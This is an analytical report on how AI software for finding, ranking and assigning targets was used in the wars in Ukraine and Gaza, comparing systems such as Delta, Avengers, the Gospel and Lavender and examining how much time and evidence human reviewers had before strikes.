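# Autonomy and AI targeting in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza: how fast human review shrank

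## How a strike is decided, and how to measure human review

Militaries now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help find, choose and hit targets, and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza are two of the best-documented cases. In Ukraine, where Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022, software helps search drone video, divide targets among units and steer drones that have lost contact with their pilots. In Gaza, where Israel has fought since Hamas and other Palestinian armed groups attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military has used software to draw up lists of buildings and people to attack. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) chose both wars as main cases for their review of the field, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, partly because information about them was accessible.

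In this report, delegation means handing a step of a decision or action from a person to a machine, and human review means a person checking the machine's output before anyone uses force. The two can vary independently. An army may delegate many steps and still check the output carefully, or delegate a single step and hardly check it at all.

### The strike cycle

Soldiers call the series of steps in an attack the kill chain; a plainer name is the strike cycle. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A slightly different split makes it easier to see where a person might be checking something: find, identify, decide, approve, guide, hit and assess.

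Suppose a Russian howitzer stands under trees behind the front. A Ukrainian reconnaissance drone films the tree line, and an analyst notices a long straight shape among the branches (find). She compares it with earlier pictures, works out its coordinates and checks whether it is a working gun, a wreck or a wooden decoy (identify). An officer considers whether the gun is worth a strike, which weapon could reach it and who might be in the farmhouse beside the trees (decide). A commander with the authority to order the attack says yes (approve). A pilot then flies a small explosive drone toward the gun (guide), the drone explodes (hit), and the first drone films the result so the unit can judge whether to strike again (assess).

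A machine can take over nearly any of these steps. Target recognition software, which finds and classifies possible targets in an image, can watch the video and mark the gun. Another program can rank the gun against the morning's other targets and suggest the nearest drone team. Once the pilot has selected the gun on screen, software on the drone can keep it aimed at the gun if jamming (radio noise) cuts the link to the pilot. Approval is the one step an army can delegate without sophisticated software, by letting attacks go ahead unless somebody objects.

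The attraction is speed. The ministry says that when people coordinate by hand, 15 to 20 minutes or more pass between an observer's sighting and the first shot, long enough for the gun to move. Much of the delay can come before any weapon is on its way. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes an American strike on Baghdad in April 2003 that followed a supposed sighting of Saddam Hussein at about 2 p.m. The bombing was over by 3, but 48 of those 60 minutes passed before a bomber was diverted to the target. A quicker cycle would not have made the strike better. Saddam survived, and American troops captured him that December.

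According to the ministry, AI shortens each step but replaces none, and it can save analysts up to 90 percent of the time they spend searching images for signs of the enemy. The ministry does not explain how it arrived at that figure. Shortening a step can also mean partly replacing it, because an analyst who spends a tenth as long on each hour of video is trusting the software to have missed nothing in the rest of the footage.

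### Three kinds of system

"AI targeting" covers at least three kinds of software, which delegate different steps.

Terminal guidance steers a drone through the last part of its flight to a target that a person has already chosen. In Ukraine this is typically an FPV (first-person-view) drone, which is small and cheap and which a pilot flies through its own camera, usually into the target. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) sets out the 2023 US directive on autonomy in weapons, under which such a drone counts as semi-autonomous because it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once active, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The technical difference between the two can be small. If the same drone also has target recognition and can lock onto whatever it classifies as a vehicle, the machine also chooses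 the target.

Battle management software merges sensor reports into one picture and helps assign weapons to targets. Ukraine's Delta, for example, takes in drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send by chatbot. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people behind a single FPV drone strike, among them the pilot, an operator watching the sensor feeds, an engineer preparing the payload and the commander who decides whether to strike. Software that coordinates such teams does part of the finding, identifying and deciding. Bondar and Mande expect the lethal decision to move to this software, even though it looks nothing like a robot weapon. They want the American definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any software that can select targets and direct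 force, as well as the drones that carry the explosive.

A target-generation system proposes people or places to attack, and a person formally approves them. Israel's Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures. In a November 2023 statement quoted by DiNapoli, the Israeli military said the system gives recommendations to an intelligence researcher, with the goal that they fully match the identifications people make. Human Rights Watch concluded in 2024 that Israel's digital tools are not autonomous weapons, because they supply information and a person separately decides on the attack and carries it out. Rules written for weapons may therefore not cover them at all. The US directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and DiNapoli finds no published American policy governing a stand-alone system like the Gospel.

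These categories describe uses more than they describe code. The same type of recognition software, as the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* points out, might control a weapon directly or merely support a person's targeting decision. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross.)

### In the loop and on the loop

Governments tend to answer worries about delegation by saying that a human is "in the loop", which means that the machine can use force only on a person's command. A human is "on the loop" if the machine can act by itself while a person watches and can override it, and "out of the loop" if no person takes part. Ukraine's defence ministry says it follows the human-in-the-loop principle and that a person makes the final decision to engage.

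The terms work fairly well for one machine and one decision, but they become ambiguous beyond that. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, gives the example of adaptive cruise control. If the loop is the whole task of driving, the driver who steers and switches the system on is in the loop. If the loop is only keeping a distance from the car ahead, the same driver is on the loop, monitoring. The howitzer case is ambiguous in the same way, because the commander is in the loop for the order to fire but out of it for the software's choice to mark the gun and ignore the truck two fields away.

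DiNapoli's more serious objection is that the phrase "in the loop" sets no minimum level of human involvement. It covers both someone who understands the target and can refuse it and someone who presses a button whenever a red light comes on. He gives the example of C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Its operator authorises each engagement, but has so little time that a former operator described it as close to the limit of human reaction. Nadibaidze and colleagues likewise find that putting a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement.

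According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), human review becomes an empty check when reviewers move too fast, cannot see the underlying data, or work in an institution that rewards speed over verification. Reviewers can be forced to move too fast by a rise in the number of proposed targets, even if no rule changes. For example, ten officers working ten-hour days have 100 hours a day between them. They can spend two hours on each target if analysts propose 50 a day, but only six minutes if software proposes 1,000.

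Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, say people facing such a backlog are likely to bundle many recommendations into one approval, defer to the machine, or alter its settings without permission. They say bundling moves the person from in the loop to on the loop while the official description stays the same. They base this forecast on psychology and a couple of quotations from Israeli officers, and have no measurements to support it. Even without a backlog, people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias. Human Rights Watch cites studies in which people kept relying on automated outputs despite contradictory information.

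The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* argues that insisting on human approval for every interception during a mass drone attack can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under preset rules. That is persuasive for air defence, where the targets are mostly incoming machines, but much less so for attacks on people and buildings, where a few more minutes may reveal a mistake. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar describes one such mistake, in which recognition software classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one. Nobody died, and the people who saw the error concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine.

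### Two duties under the law of war

Review also has a legal purpose. Under international humanitarian law, the law of war, the duty of distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the military targets. The duty of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Attackers must also take all feasible precautions, including the checks needed to make both judgements.

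For the howitzer, distinction requires the army to decide whether the shape under the trees is really a gun, and recognition software can help with that. Proportionality requires it to consider who is in the farmhouse at that hour, how far the blast will reach, and how much destroying one gun would matter that day. A collateral damage estimate gives the number of civilians the army expects the strike to kill or hurt. The army must weigh that harm against the military value of destroying the gun, which the estimate doesn't measure. A policy note from HCSS (2025), a Dutch research centre, warns that AI tools may reduce the whole assessment to a calculation and displace legal and ethical judgement.

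The rule of distinction is harder to apply to people than to guns. The law presumes that a person is a civilian, and Human Rights Watch objects that a system that scores a whole population for suspicious behaviour creates the opposite presumption. The ICRC said in a submission to the United Nations that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must themselves determine whether it is lawful, though machines may do some of the technical tasks. A reviewer who only confirms that a name is on a list has not judged whether the person is a civilian or whether the attack is lawful.

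### Five measures

Several organisations have tried to put a standard, "meaningful human control", in place of the loop. The four definitions that DiNapoli compares vary a good deal, but time to think, adequate information and the ability to intervene recur in them. With two further questions, about how much the machine does and how often, they yield five measures that fit any of the systems in either war:

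1. Which steps of the strike cycle does the machine perform?
2. How long does a person spend on each target?
3. What evidence does that person see?
4. How late can the person still stop the attack?
5. What share of strikes is affected?

Review time is the easiest measure to quote, but it is misleading on its own. *Signals in the Noise* repeats reports that officers took as little as twenty seconds to approve outputs from Lavender, a system that reportedly scored Gaza residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Twenty seconds might be ample for recognising a tank on clear video, but it is far too short to judge from an intelligence file whether a man is a fighter.

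So the evidence shown to the reviewer matters as much as the time allowed for review. A reviewer who sees raw video or an intercepted call has grounds to disagree with the machine, unlike one who sees only a score. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes that staff should be able to see which model, data and rules shaped an output, and to reject it without disrupting the rest of the work.

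Sources disagree about whether human control must include a way to stop an attack. Three of the four definitions require some means of intervening. DiNapoli thinks this is too strict, because states already use defensive weapons that do not meet it, and he would count control that people exercise earlier, while designing and testing a system. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control during the attack itself. An FPV pilot with a working link can turn the drone away in the last second if a civilian walks into the picture. If jamming has cut the link and software is steering, the pilot can no longer do so, even if the target was a sound choice when it was made.

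Measuring the share of strikes that involve a practice helps avoid mistaking a notable case for common practice. Of nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine put under contract in 2024, Bondar could identify only about 10,000, or about 0.5%, that definitely had AI guidance, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. She cautioned that the true total might be much higher. The figure also counts drones on order, not strikes, and AI-guided drones could account for a larger share of successful strikes if they hit more often.

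### Types of evidence

Almost all the evidence for these measures is partial, and each type can mislead. Anonymous testimony, above all from Israeli officers, gives the closest view of how people checked targets, but outsiders cannot tell how typical a speaker's unit was or why he talked. Official statements set out rules, but an army may accurately describe a rule that its officers follow carelessly. Manufacturers have products to sell, and Bondar and Mande complain of "marketing noise" about drone autonomy. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) attributes its story to one drone developer, whose account Kyiv has not confirmed. Leaked documents may be genuine and still lack context. Human Rights Watch found population and troop data that the Israeli military had put online, apparently in error, and could match the data to November 2023 but could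 not confirm their use. Combat video seldom shows whether a pilot or a program was steering. Armies also choose which clips to release, and a drone without a link may leave no video. Outside analysts depend on these materials too. Nadibaidze and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify the accounts independently, and Human Rights Watch could not document when or where Israeli forces used the tools it examined.

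## What each side had built before its war began

When the Gaza war began in October 2023, Israel had a military directorate dedicated to producing targets and software that helped it produce them in bulk. Ukraine entered the full-scale war in February 2022 with software for sharing the positions of targets and passing them to gun crews, but people still found the targets and flew the drones.

### Running out of targets

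Israeli intelligence officers keep a list of approved targets, the target bank, and add to it between wars. Once a war began, the air force could get through the list faster than they could extend it. In past conflicts it ran out after a few weeks, according to RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, from a British defence research institute. That happened in the seven-week war of 2014. In May 2021 it took only days. Israel hit as many targets in 11 days as in the whole of the 2014 war, and JINSA's *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021) reports that the military had used up much of its prepared list by the second half of the fighting. (Retired American officers wrote the assessment for JINSA, a pro-Israel institute in Washington, after a visit to Israel.)

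Targets also go out of date. According to The Jerusalem Post, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, moved people and weapons to new hiding places in the first days of a conflict. A rocket crew reveals its position when it fires, but a commander who has moved is much harder to find. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham has said that the military, under political pressure to keep going, bombed some places twice.

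The Israeli military set up its targets directorate in March 2019, soon after Aviv Kochavi became chief of staff. Abraham told Democracy Now! (2023) that this was a good date for the start of AI target-making in Gaza, though he said his knowledge was partial and that military censors had vetted everything he published. In a speech covered by JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month as it did in a year’* (2022), Kochavi said the directorate had needed almost no new sensors because it connected existing ones to AI. To make those connections, according to JINSA, the military moved data from many older systems into a single database that algorithms could search, rewrote its secrecy rules, and disbanded some intelligence units that were ineffective or resisted the change.

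### How much faster the work became

In a 2023 interview, Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, Kochavi said the military used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year. In May 2021, once the directorate's "machine" was running, he said, it produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. He recalled that a senior general had told him before that war that "artificial intelligence doesn't win wars", and that he asked the general for his view again afterwards.

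Other insiders remember a different starting point. Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who had advised the Israeli government on targeting, gave one estimate to Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*. The figures imply very different gains.

| Source of the figures | Earlier pace | Later pace | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi to Ynetnews | 50 a year in Gaza | 100 a day in May 2021 | 730 times |
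| Mimran to Brumfiel | 50 to 100 in 300 days, from 20 officers | about 200 in 10 to 12 days | 50 to 120 times |
| The Jerusalem Post | 10 in 10 days | about 100 in 10 days | 10 times |
| Kochavi's speech in JNS | a year's targets | the same number in a month or two | 6 to 12 times |

These figures measure different things. In his interview, Kochavi compared an ordinary year with days of open war, when fighters expose themselves by firing, so some of the 730-fold gain did not come from software. His speech covered several fronts, including Syria. Mimran estimated how many targets the software could suggest, whereas The Jerusalem Post counted targets that the unit had found and approved. A tenfold gain in approved targets is probably the better guide to ordinary work, and even that would put heavy pressure on the people approving them.

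By October 2023 the directorate had identified several thousand targets in Gaza, according to Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*.

### The Gospel in May 2021

The best-known of the new tools was the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, developed it, and Brumfiel traces one of its earliest public mentions to an innovation award in 2020. The NZ Herald describes it as software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms that lets soldiers query a store of intercepted communications, satellite footage and social media data known as "the pool". It can compare years of satellite images and detect tiny changes in the ground that suggest someone has buried a rocket launcher or dug a tunnel. An intelligence analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank.

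Israel said it struck 1,500 targets in May 2021, and Brumfiel attributes about 200 of them, or 13 percent, to the Gospel. That attribution is shaky, and it is safer to credit the 200 to Unit 8200's AI tools generally. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* covers a talk by the unit's head of AI, a colonel identified only as Yoav. He said "new digital methods" had helped produce 200 new targets, but the tool he went on to describe ranks people. It starts from a group of known members, works out who is close to them, calculates relevant features of those contacts, ranks them, and applies a threshold, the score above which someone becomes a possible target. Officers' feedback then adjusts the algorithm. *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy, also links the 200 to this tool,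 which was used to find missile commanders and anti-tank fighters.

Kochavi's figures could be consistent with this total if the machine ran for only part of the war. A hundred targets a day for all 11 days would make 1,100, of which the military would have attacked 550. But Kochavi was counting from the moment someone switched the machine on, and he did not say when that was. The JINSA assessment places the burst in the second half of the war, when the military generated "several hundred targets of opportunity in a matter of days". If the machine ran for four days at Kochavi's rate and the military attacked half the targets, it would have made 200 strikes.

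The 13 percent figure probably understates software's role. JINSA reports that machine learning had also helped analysts compile the prewar target files, and most of Israel's early targets came from those files.

### The missing rejections

The same authors found a flaw in the data. The algorithms learned from past targets, but the military had kept no record of the candidates that analysts had examined and rejected, so the data left out the cases in which a person had disagreed with the first reading of the evidence. Software that learns to recognise rocket launchers needs examples of launchers and of other things. Random fields and rooftops are easy to supply but teach it little. Near misses are much more useful, such as a length of water pipe that looked like a launch tube until somebody checked.

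Without examples that analysts had rejected, it is hard to train the software not to flag something harmless, or to measure how often it does. JINSA describes a "virtuous cycle" in which the algorithms got better at finding targets as new data came in. If that data consisted mostly of examples that analysts had accepted, the same cycle could have repeated the analysts' mistakes on a larger scale.

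The finding is credible partly because the document otherwise praises Israeli targeting. It is less clear how long the flaw lasted. Colonel Yoav's tool used officers' feedback, so at least one team was recording some of their objections by the time he spoke. Blaise Misztal, JINSA's vice president for policy, told Brumfiel in December 2023 that he hoped the military had fixed the problem in the intervening two years, but he did not know whether it had.

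### The "human bottleneck"

*The Human-Machine Team* (2021), a short book in English by Y.S., who gave his rank as brigadier general, explains the reasoning behind these systems in detail. Y.S. is Yossi Sariel, who had championed the Gospel. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, confirmed that he was the commander of Unit 8200.

Sariel's main example is a war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, which hides rocket launchers among houses. He asks the reader to imagine 80,000 targets ready before the war and 1,500 new ones each day of fighting. He writes that thousands of intelligence staff would need years to prepare such a list by hand, and within weeks or months they could no longer be sure which entries were still valid. Adding staff during the war would not help enough, in his view, because people are a "human bottleneck" both in locating new targets and deciding whether to approve them.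 He argues that a team of people and machines could "blast the bottleneck wide open" and so speed up both tasks.

So the book treats both searching and approval as things that slow an army down, though Sariel does not propose abolishing approval. He says the team would make "mutual" decisions and help to monitor ethical issues. He also wants the software to track whether fighters are at a launcher and when the military could hit it without harming civilians. If that worked, strikes would be more discriminating. But he never says how long a person should spend on each target, or what happens when the machine produces more targets than people can check. Reviewing 1,500 new targets a day at two hours each would take 300 officers working ten-hour days.

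He compares the partnership to *havruta*, the Jewish practice of studying texts in pairs, and retells a Talmudic story about Rabbi Yohanan. The rabbi's old study partner gave 24 reasons why each of his ideas was wrong. After that partner died, a new one gave 24 reasons why each idea was right, and the rabbi despaired because he learned nothing. By that standard, a reviewer is useful to the extent that he raises objections, which takes time.

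In his book, Sariel also proposes that analysts query data the way people use Google, where hardly anyone looks at the second page of results. Analysts used to read through hundreds or thousands of items to find one that mattered. Querying is far quicker, but the ranking then determines what analysts see, including whether they ever see the item that would clear a suspect.

Officially, people stayed in charge. In April 2022, Siman-Tov reported in *Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection* that Unit 8200's commander believed machines would not replace people in intelligence decisions for the foreseeable future. That view is consistent with the "mutual" decisions in the book.

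### What review involved before October 2023

Israeli intelligence officers told reporters in 2024 that in earlier wars, colleagues would discuss whether a person was a legitimate target, and a legal adviser would then sign off. One official who had worked on targeting in previous Gaza operations said the military had not bombed the homes of junior Hamas members. Abraham similarly says that only a few senior leaders had been at risk of a strike that would kill everyone in the house. With so few people eligible, officers had time to discuss each one.

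JINSA's fuller account of May 2021 describes legal vetting of the proposed target, the method of attack and the expected harm to civilians. The Israeli military telephoned residents, sent text messages and dropped leaflets, and shortly before some strikes it hit the roof with a small munition as a last warning. It assigned several surveillance aircraft or other sensors to each target, often for hours, to see whether civilians had left. These precautions let some fighters escape and tied up sensors that could have watched other targets.

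The paper concludes that Israel had complied with the law of war. It relies heavily on what Israeli officials said, which is better evidence of the rules than of practice. It also explains that Israel could be patient because its Iron Dome air defences were stopping about 90 percent of the rockets headed for populated areas, so commanders felt less urgency about destroying the launchers. It warns American forces that such precautions might not be feasible in other wars.

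None of these accounts includes the time a reviewer spent on each target, but Mimran's estimate allows a rough calculation of the total effort. Twenty officers working for 300 days put in 6,000 officer-days, so if they produced 50 to 100 targets and did nothing else, each target took 60 to 120 officer-days. Most of that time went into finding and identifying the target rather than reviewing a finished file. But officers who pieced a file together by hand had to examine the evidence, so they knew where it was weak. When software took over the search, the final review became the main chance for a person to notice a mistake.

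### Ukraine and Russia before February 2022

Ukraine's early targeting software, much of it written by volunteers, came out of the war in the Donbas, the eastern region where government troops had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014. GIS Arta took a target's coordinates from an observer or a drone crew and helped artillery commanders choose which guns should fire. Delta, now the army's main battle management software, began as a shared digital map of enemy positions made by Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteer drone enthusiasts. Both shortened the time between sighting a target and firing at it, mainly by replacing radio calls and paper maps. A person still had to spot the gun or vehicle, identify it and order the attack.

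Russia had the Lancet, a loitering munition (a small aircraft with a warhead that can circle over an area before it dives). Its manufacturer, ZALA Aero, unveiled it in 2019 and advertised that it could find and hit targets autonomously. In ordinary use, an operator chose the target from its camera's video. Like most drones on both sides, it depended on a video link that jamming could cut.

Ukraine had no equivalent of Sariel's plan. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, found a widespread desire to replace soldiers with unmanned systems, but no written strategy and no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. Drone autonomy developed piecemeal, in response to Russian advances, the market and Chinese export controls on parts. The Ukrainian military began buying AI-enhanced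 drones in quantity only in 2024, two years into the full-scale war. Ukraine's motive also differed, because it was short of soldiers and its pilots kept losing their links to their drones, while Israel had plenty of bombs and aircraft but too few approved targets.

Israel had built target-generation systems, and a senior officer had come to see human approval as an obstacle, before the war that began in October 2023, so that war cannot explain either development. Earlier wars can partly explain them, since the air force ran short of targets in 2014, five years before the directorate existed, and tried out the new tools in the fighting of 2021. In Ukraine, the shared maps and artillery software also grew out of earlier fighting, but most of the work on self-steering drones came after February 2022, when jamming made pilots' links to their drones unreliable.

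## Ukraine from 2022: software that finds and assigns targets

Before 2022 the Ukrainian army mostly resisted the Delta software and kept to paper maps and radios, according to Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of the volunteer group that made it. That changed when Russian columns drove toward Kyiv. Working inside the nearly encircled city, Honchar used Delta to combine intelligence reports, including tips from civilians who had watched tanks pass their houses, into a live picture of the advance. Within days Ukrainian troops were striking its weak points. This account comes from *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report from command posts on the eastern front. In the summer of 2022, according to The Japan Times (2022), headquarters sent Delta to the southern front as well, though it had barely been tested in battle.

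Delta was still mainly a map, while GIS Arta did more of the assigning. According to New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023), gun crews marked themselves as available, much as Uber drivers do. When a user touched a target on the screen, the program highlighted the batteries within range, taking into account the type of target and suitable ammunition. It might propose a mortar for infantry in the open and a howitzer for a vehicle. A person still found the target and gave the order to fire, as before the invasion.

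The defence ministry took Delta over in 2023, and its developers kept adding applications to the map. By late 2024 they had added a schedule for drone flights, live video and a messaging service, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's long-delayed plan to connect its sensors and weapons.) The developers were then aiming for 100,000 users. In August 2025 the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, made Delta the single channel for data exchange at all levels of command, according to the ministry's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*. Two months later the ministry reported in *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework* that the number of new users per month had risen by 30 percent.

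### One target, step by step

Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* reports that drones provide 86 percent of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders. A typical target therefore first appears on video. James Andreasen, an American helicopter instructor, spent six months with the US military's assistance group for Ukraine. In *Borrow What Works*, published by the Modern War Institute, he follows one such target, a vehicle, through the system.

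The operator in his example has picked thirty live feeds by unit and location from a much larger pool, and has them on screen in Vezha ("tower"), Delta's video application. In the background, a second program, Avengers, searches the connected video for military equipment. It detects a probable vehicle in a feed from another unit's drone, and an alert flashes beside that feed. CSIS reports that Vezha also moves feeds with fighting or troop movements up the queue and feeds over empty fields down, which influences where people look.

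A person now examines the picture and classifies the object as specifically as the evidence allows, for example as "howitzer", "car", "personnel" or "unknown". Once this person publishes it, the object appears on the shared map with its coordinates, the time, an image and the name or handle of whoever reported it. Analysts can correct the label later, and other crews can add sightings.

The next step is to choose a weapon. A Delta module called Target Hub lists the friendly units able to hit the target, and an officer sends the order to one of them, according to Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers "Uber" for strikes*. The module also marks targets that another unit is already handling, so that two crews do not waste drones on the same target, according to *DELTA has introduced a module that facilitates the coordination of fire missions*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

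In Andreasen's example, the local commander has already given the people under him authority to engage valid targets in his area, so nobody needs to ask him to approve an attack on this vehicle. A crew launches a drone, which a pilot usually flies. Afterwards someone records the result in Delta, where the next unit can see how often others have attacked the same object and whether it is already a wreck.

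Méheut and Konovalova watched a faster version of this in an underground command post. Software framed Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue and doubtful cases in orange. It then put a red frame around a Russian soldier sprinting along a tree line. A duty officer logged his coordinates, a marker appeared on every nearby unit's map, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first one missed, so the officer sent the location and the video to drone teams from two other units.

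Besides video, the software uses sound and messages. Microphones in the Zvook network pick up the sound of drones and missiles, and a detection typically reaches Delta within 12 seconds. CSIS puts Zvook's false positive rate at 1.6 percent. Another program, Griselda, extracts intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian messages.

Comparable figures for Avengers are harder to find. The ministry says Avengers finds 70 percent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes and takes about 2.2 seconds per item, Andreasen reports. People have to spot the other 30 percent. The figures also omit precision, the share of flagged objects that the software identifies correctly. If half the alerts are false, reviewers will learn to distrust them, but if only one in a thousand is false, they may stop looking carefully long before they see a false one.

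### More strikes, or more records

The system's workload has grown quickly. In September 2024 the ministry said Avengers was detecting about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week. In August 2025 Shmyhal said Delta supported attacks on more than 2,000 targets a day. By June 2026 troops were logging over 6,600 drone strikes a day, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (*The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*). Delta then carried 75,000 video streams a day, and troops were adding 8 million objects to its map each month.

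The ministry's monthly total of confirmed hits nearly doubled between January and June 2026, from 105,798 to 200,218, but some of this growth probably comes from more complete recording. In early 2026 the ministry replaced paper reports on drone missions with a module in Delta, and units earn points for the hits they can confirm there. Both changes give soldiers reasons to record strikes that earlier counts might have missed. If the monthly totals rose steadily, they add up to about 900,000 hits in half a year, yet in the same announcement the ministry reported 820,000 strike reports for the whole of the past year, so the two figures must count different things.

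### From three days to three minutes

Claims about speed go back to the first months of the war. The Asia Business Daily's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program* repeated one from the London Times in May 2022. *Ukraine Conflict*, a trade-press article from June 2022, gave a more dramatic figure but warned that results would vary. Briefly's *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking* summarises what Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, told Business Insider about Delta.

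| Who supplied the figure | Software | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Times, in The Asia Business Daily, May 2022 | GIS Arta | 20 minutes | 1 to 2 minutes |
| *Ukraine Conflict*, June 2022 | GIS Arta | 20 minutes | under a minute in some cases |
| New America, May 2023 | GIS Arta | no figure | 30 to 45 seconds at best |
| 8th Corps, in Euromaidan Press | Delta (Target Hub) | up to 3 days | minutes |
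| Myronenko, in Briefly | Delta | up to 72 hours | minutes |
| A battalion chief of staff, to Méheut and Konovalova, August 2026 | Delta | at least 20 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |

All of these figures come from people with an interest in the software's success or from reporters relaying their claims, and they measure different intervals. The battalion officer measured the time from a unit's report of an enemy position to the first artillery rounds. His figure is the most believable, partly because it is modest. It is still slower than the one to two minutes reported in 2022, even though the software had been developed for four more years, which suggests the early figures described the best cases.

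The three-day figure covers the old procedure, in which, as the 8th Corps describes it, somebody wrote a target report, passed it up the chain of command and waited for a decision. Target Hub removed all three steps. An army could have saved much of that time without any AI by letting lower-ranking officers decide. Euromaidan Press blames the old delays on a Soviet habit of deciding everything at the top.

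Noah Sylvia reaches a similar conclusion in RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* (November 2026). He writes that AI has contributed less to Ukraine's success than connecting its systems has, and that it would be inaccurate to call the Ukrainian military an AI-enabled force. Those systems are still not fully connected. Artillery units also use a program called Kropyva, which CSIS found only partly integrated with Delta in 2024, and in June 2026 the 7th Rapid Response Corps announced its own artillery command system in *"Prometheus" brings firepower*.

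### Palantir and the planners

Delta is Ukrainian, but the American data company Palantir has also supplied software. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, visited Kyiv in June 2022. The Insider's *General AI* (2026), citing Time magazine, reports that by early 2024 the Ukrainian military was using Palantir's technology to analyse intelligence and plan operations. A small team in Kyiv adapts the software to needs at the front. Gotham, one of Palantir's best-known products, gathers data from satellites, radar, bank transactions and social media and looks for links among people, objects and events. Palantir markets it as an "AI-powered kill chain". The contribution of Palantir's software to strikes in Ukraine is harder to measure than Delta's, for which the ministry publishes monthly totals.

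Ukraine is now building its own planning tools. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack*, identifies planning as the layer that Palantir still held. Marichka, which developers presented in July 2026, works somewhat like ChatGPT on a closed military network. It calculates the balance of forces, offers the commander options and models how each might go. One military official told Hromadske that headquarters at brigade level and above need 6 to 12 hours to decide on an operation, and that the system could settle the same questions in minutes. The developers stress that the commander still makes the decision. The defence ministry's AI centre, founded in March 2026, has also built SPECTR, a chatbot that answers questions using data from Delta and other software.

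Officers also learn which reports are weak during those hours of staff work, as Israeli officers did when they built target files by hand. A commander who picks from a list of finished options may therefore decide just as freely but know less. Sylvia, whose doubts are more practical, thinks such tools help only where the data feeds are good, the staff understand the model's limits and the model is useful despite them, and he finds that combination rare.

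### Combat video becomes training data

In 2022 a team of volunteers, who later became the ministry's Avengers team, collected footage from cameras beside major roads and labelled the Russian equipment in it to train software to recognise vehicles. When Russian forces withdrew from the north, the models trained on roadside views became much less useful. The team had to start again with drone video, in which objects vary in size, angle and resolution.

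According to CSIS, volunteers and private companies helped the Ukrainian developers label frames under a common standard, which covered such things as season and image quality, to produce a "universal military data set". The developers also kept a separate set of test images, with tanks in unusual colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets, to measure false alarms on pictures the software had never seen. JINSA reports that in 2021 the Israeli military had no record of rejected targets to use for such a test. The Ukrainian developers then found that several small models, each trained for one type of footage, were more accurate than one large one.

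A far bigger store of raw video exists outside the ministry. War Room (2025) reports that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit, has gathered 2 million hours (228 years) of combat footage since 2022 from more than 15,000 drone crews. AI developers elsewhere have no comparable collection.

Ukraine trades access to its combat footage. Vetted companies can train models on selected footage inside a protected environment, but they can't take the data away. In spring 2026, the defence minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, described such a platform with millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to RBC-Ukraine. After meeting Karp that May, he said that partners train on real data from a modern war and Ukraine gets autonomous systems sooner in return.

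Governments also want access. Britain signed an agreement on 24 August 2026 that will let it train models on the Avengers data. It may use those models for decision support and for identifying targets, Rozouvan reports in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*. But Kyiv seems to guard its data more closely than its software. Germany is set to become the first NATO country to adopt Delta, but without access to Ukraine's combat data, Mukhina (2026) reports in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*.

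The war could affect AI long after the fighting ends. A ceasefire would stop the supply of new footage, but companies and armies would keep the models they had trained, along with thousands of Ukrainian soldiers' judgements about what a target looks like. A British model trained on those judgements might then be used in a country where the trucks, uniforms and civilians all look different.

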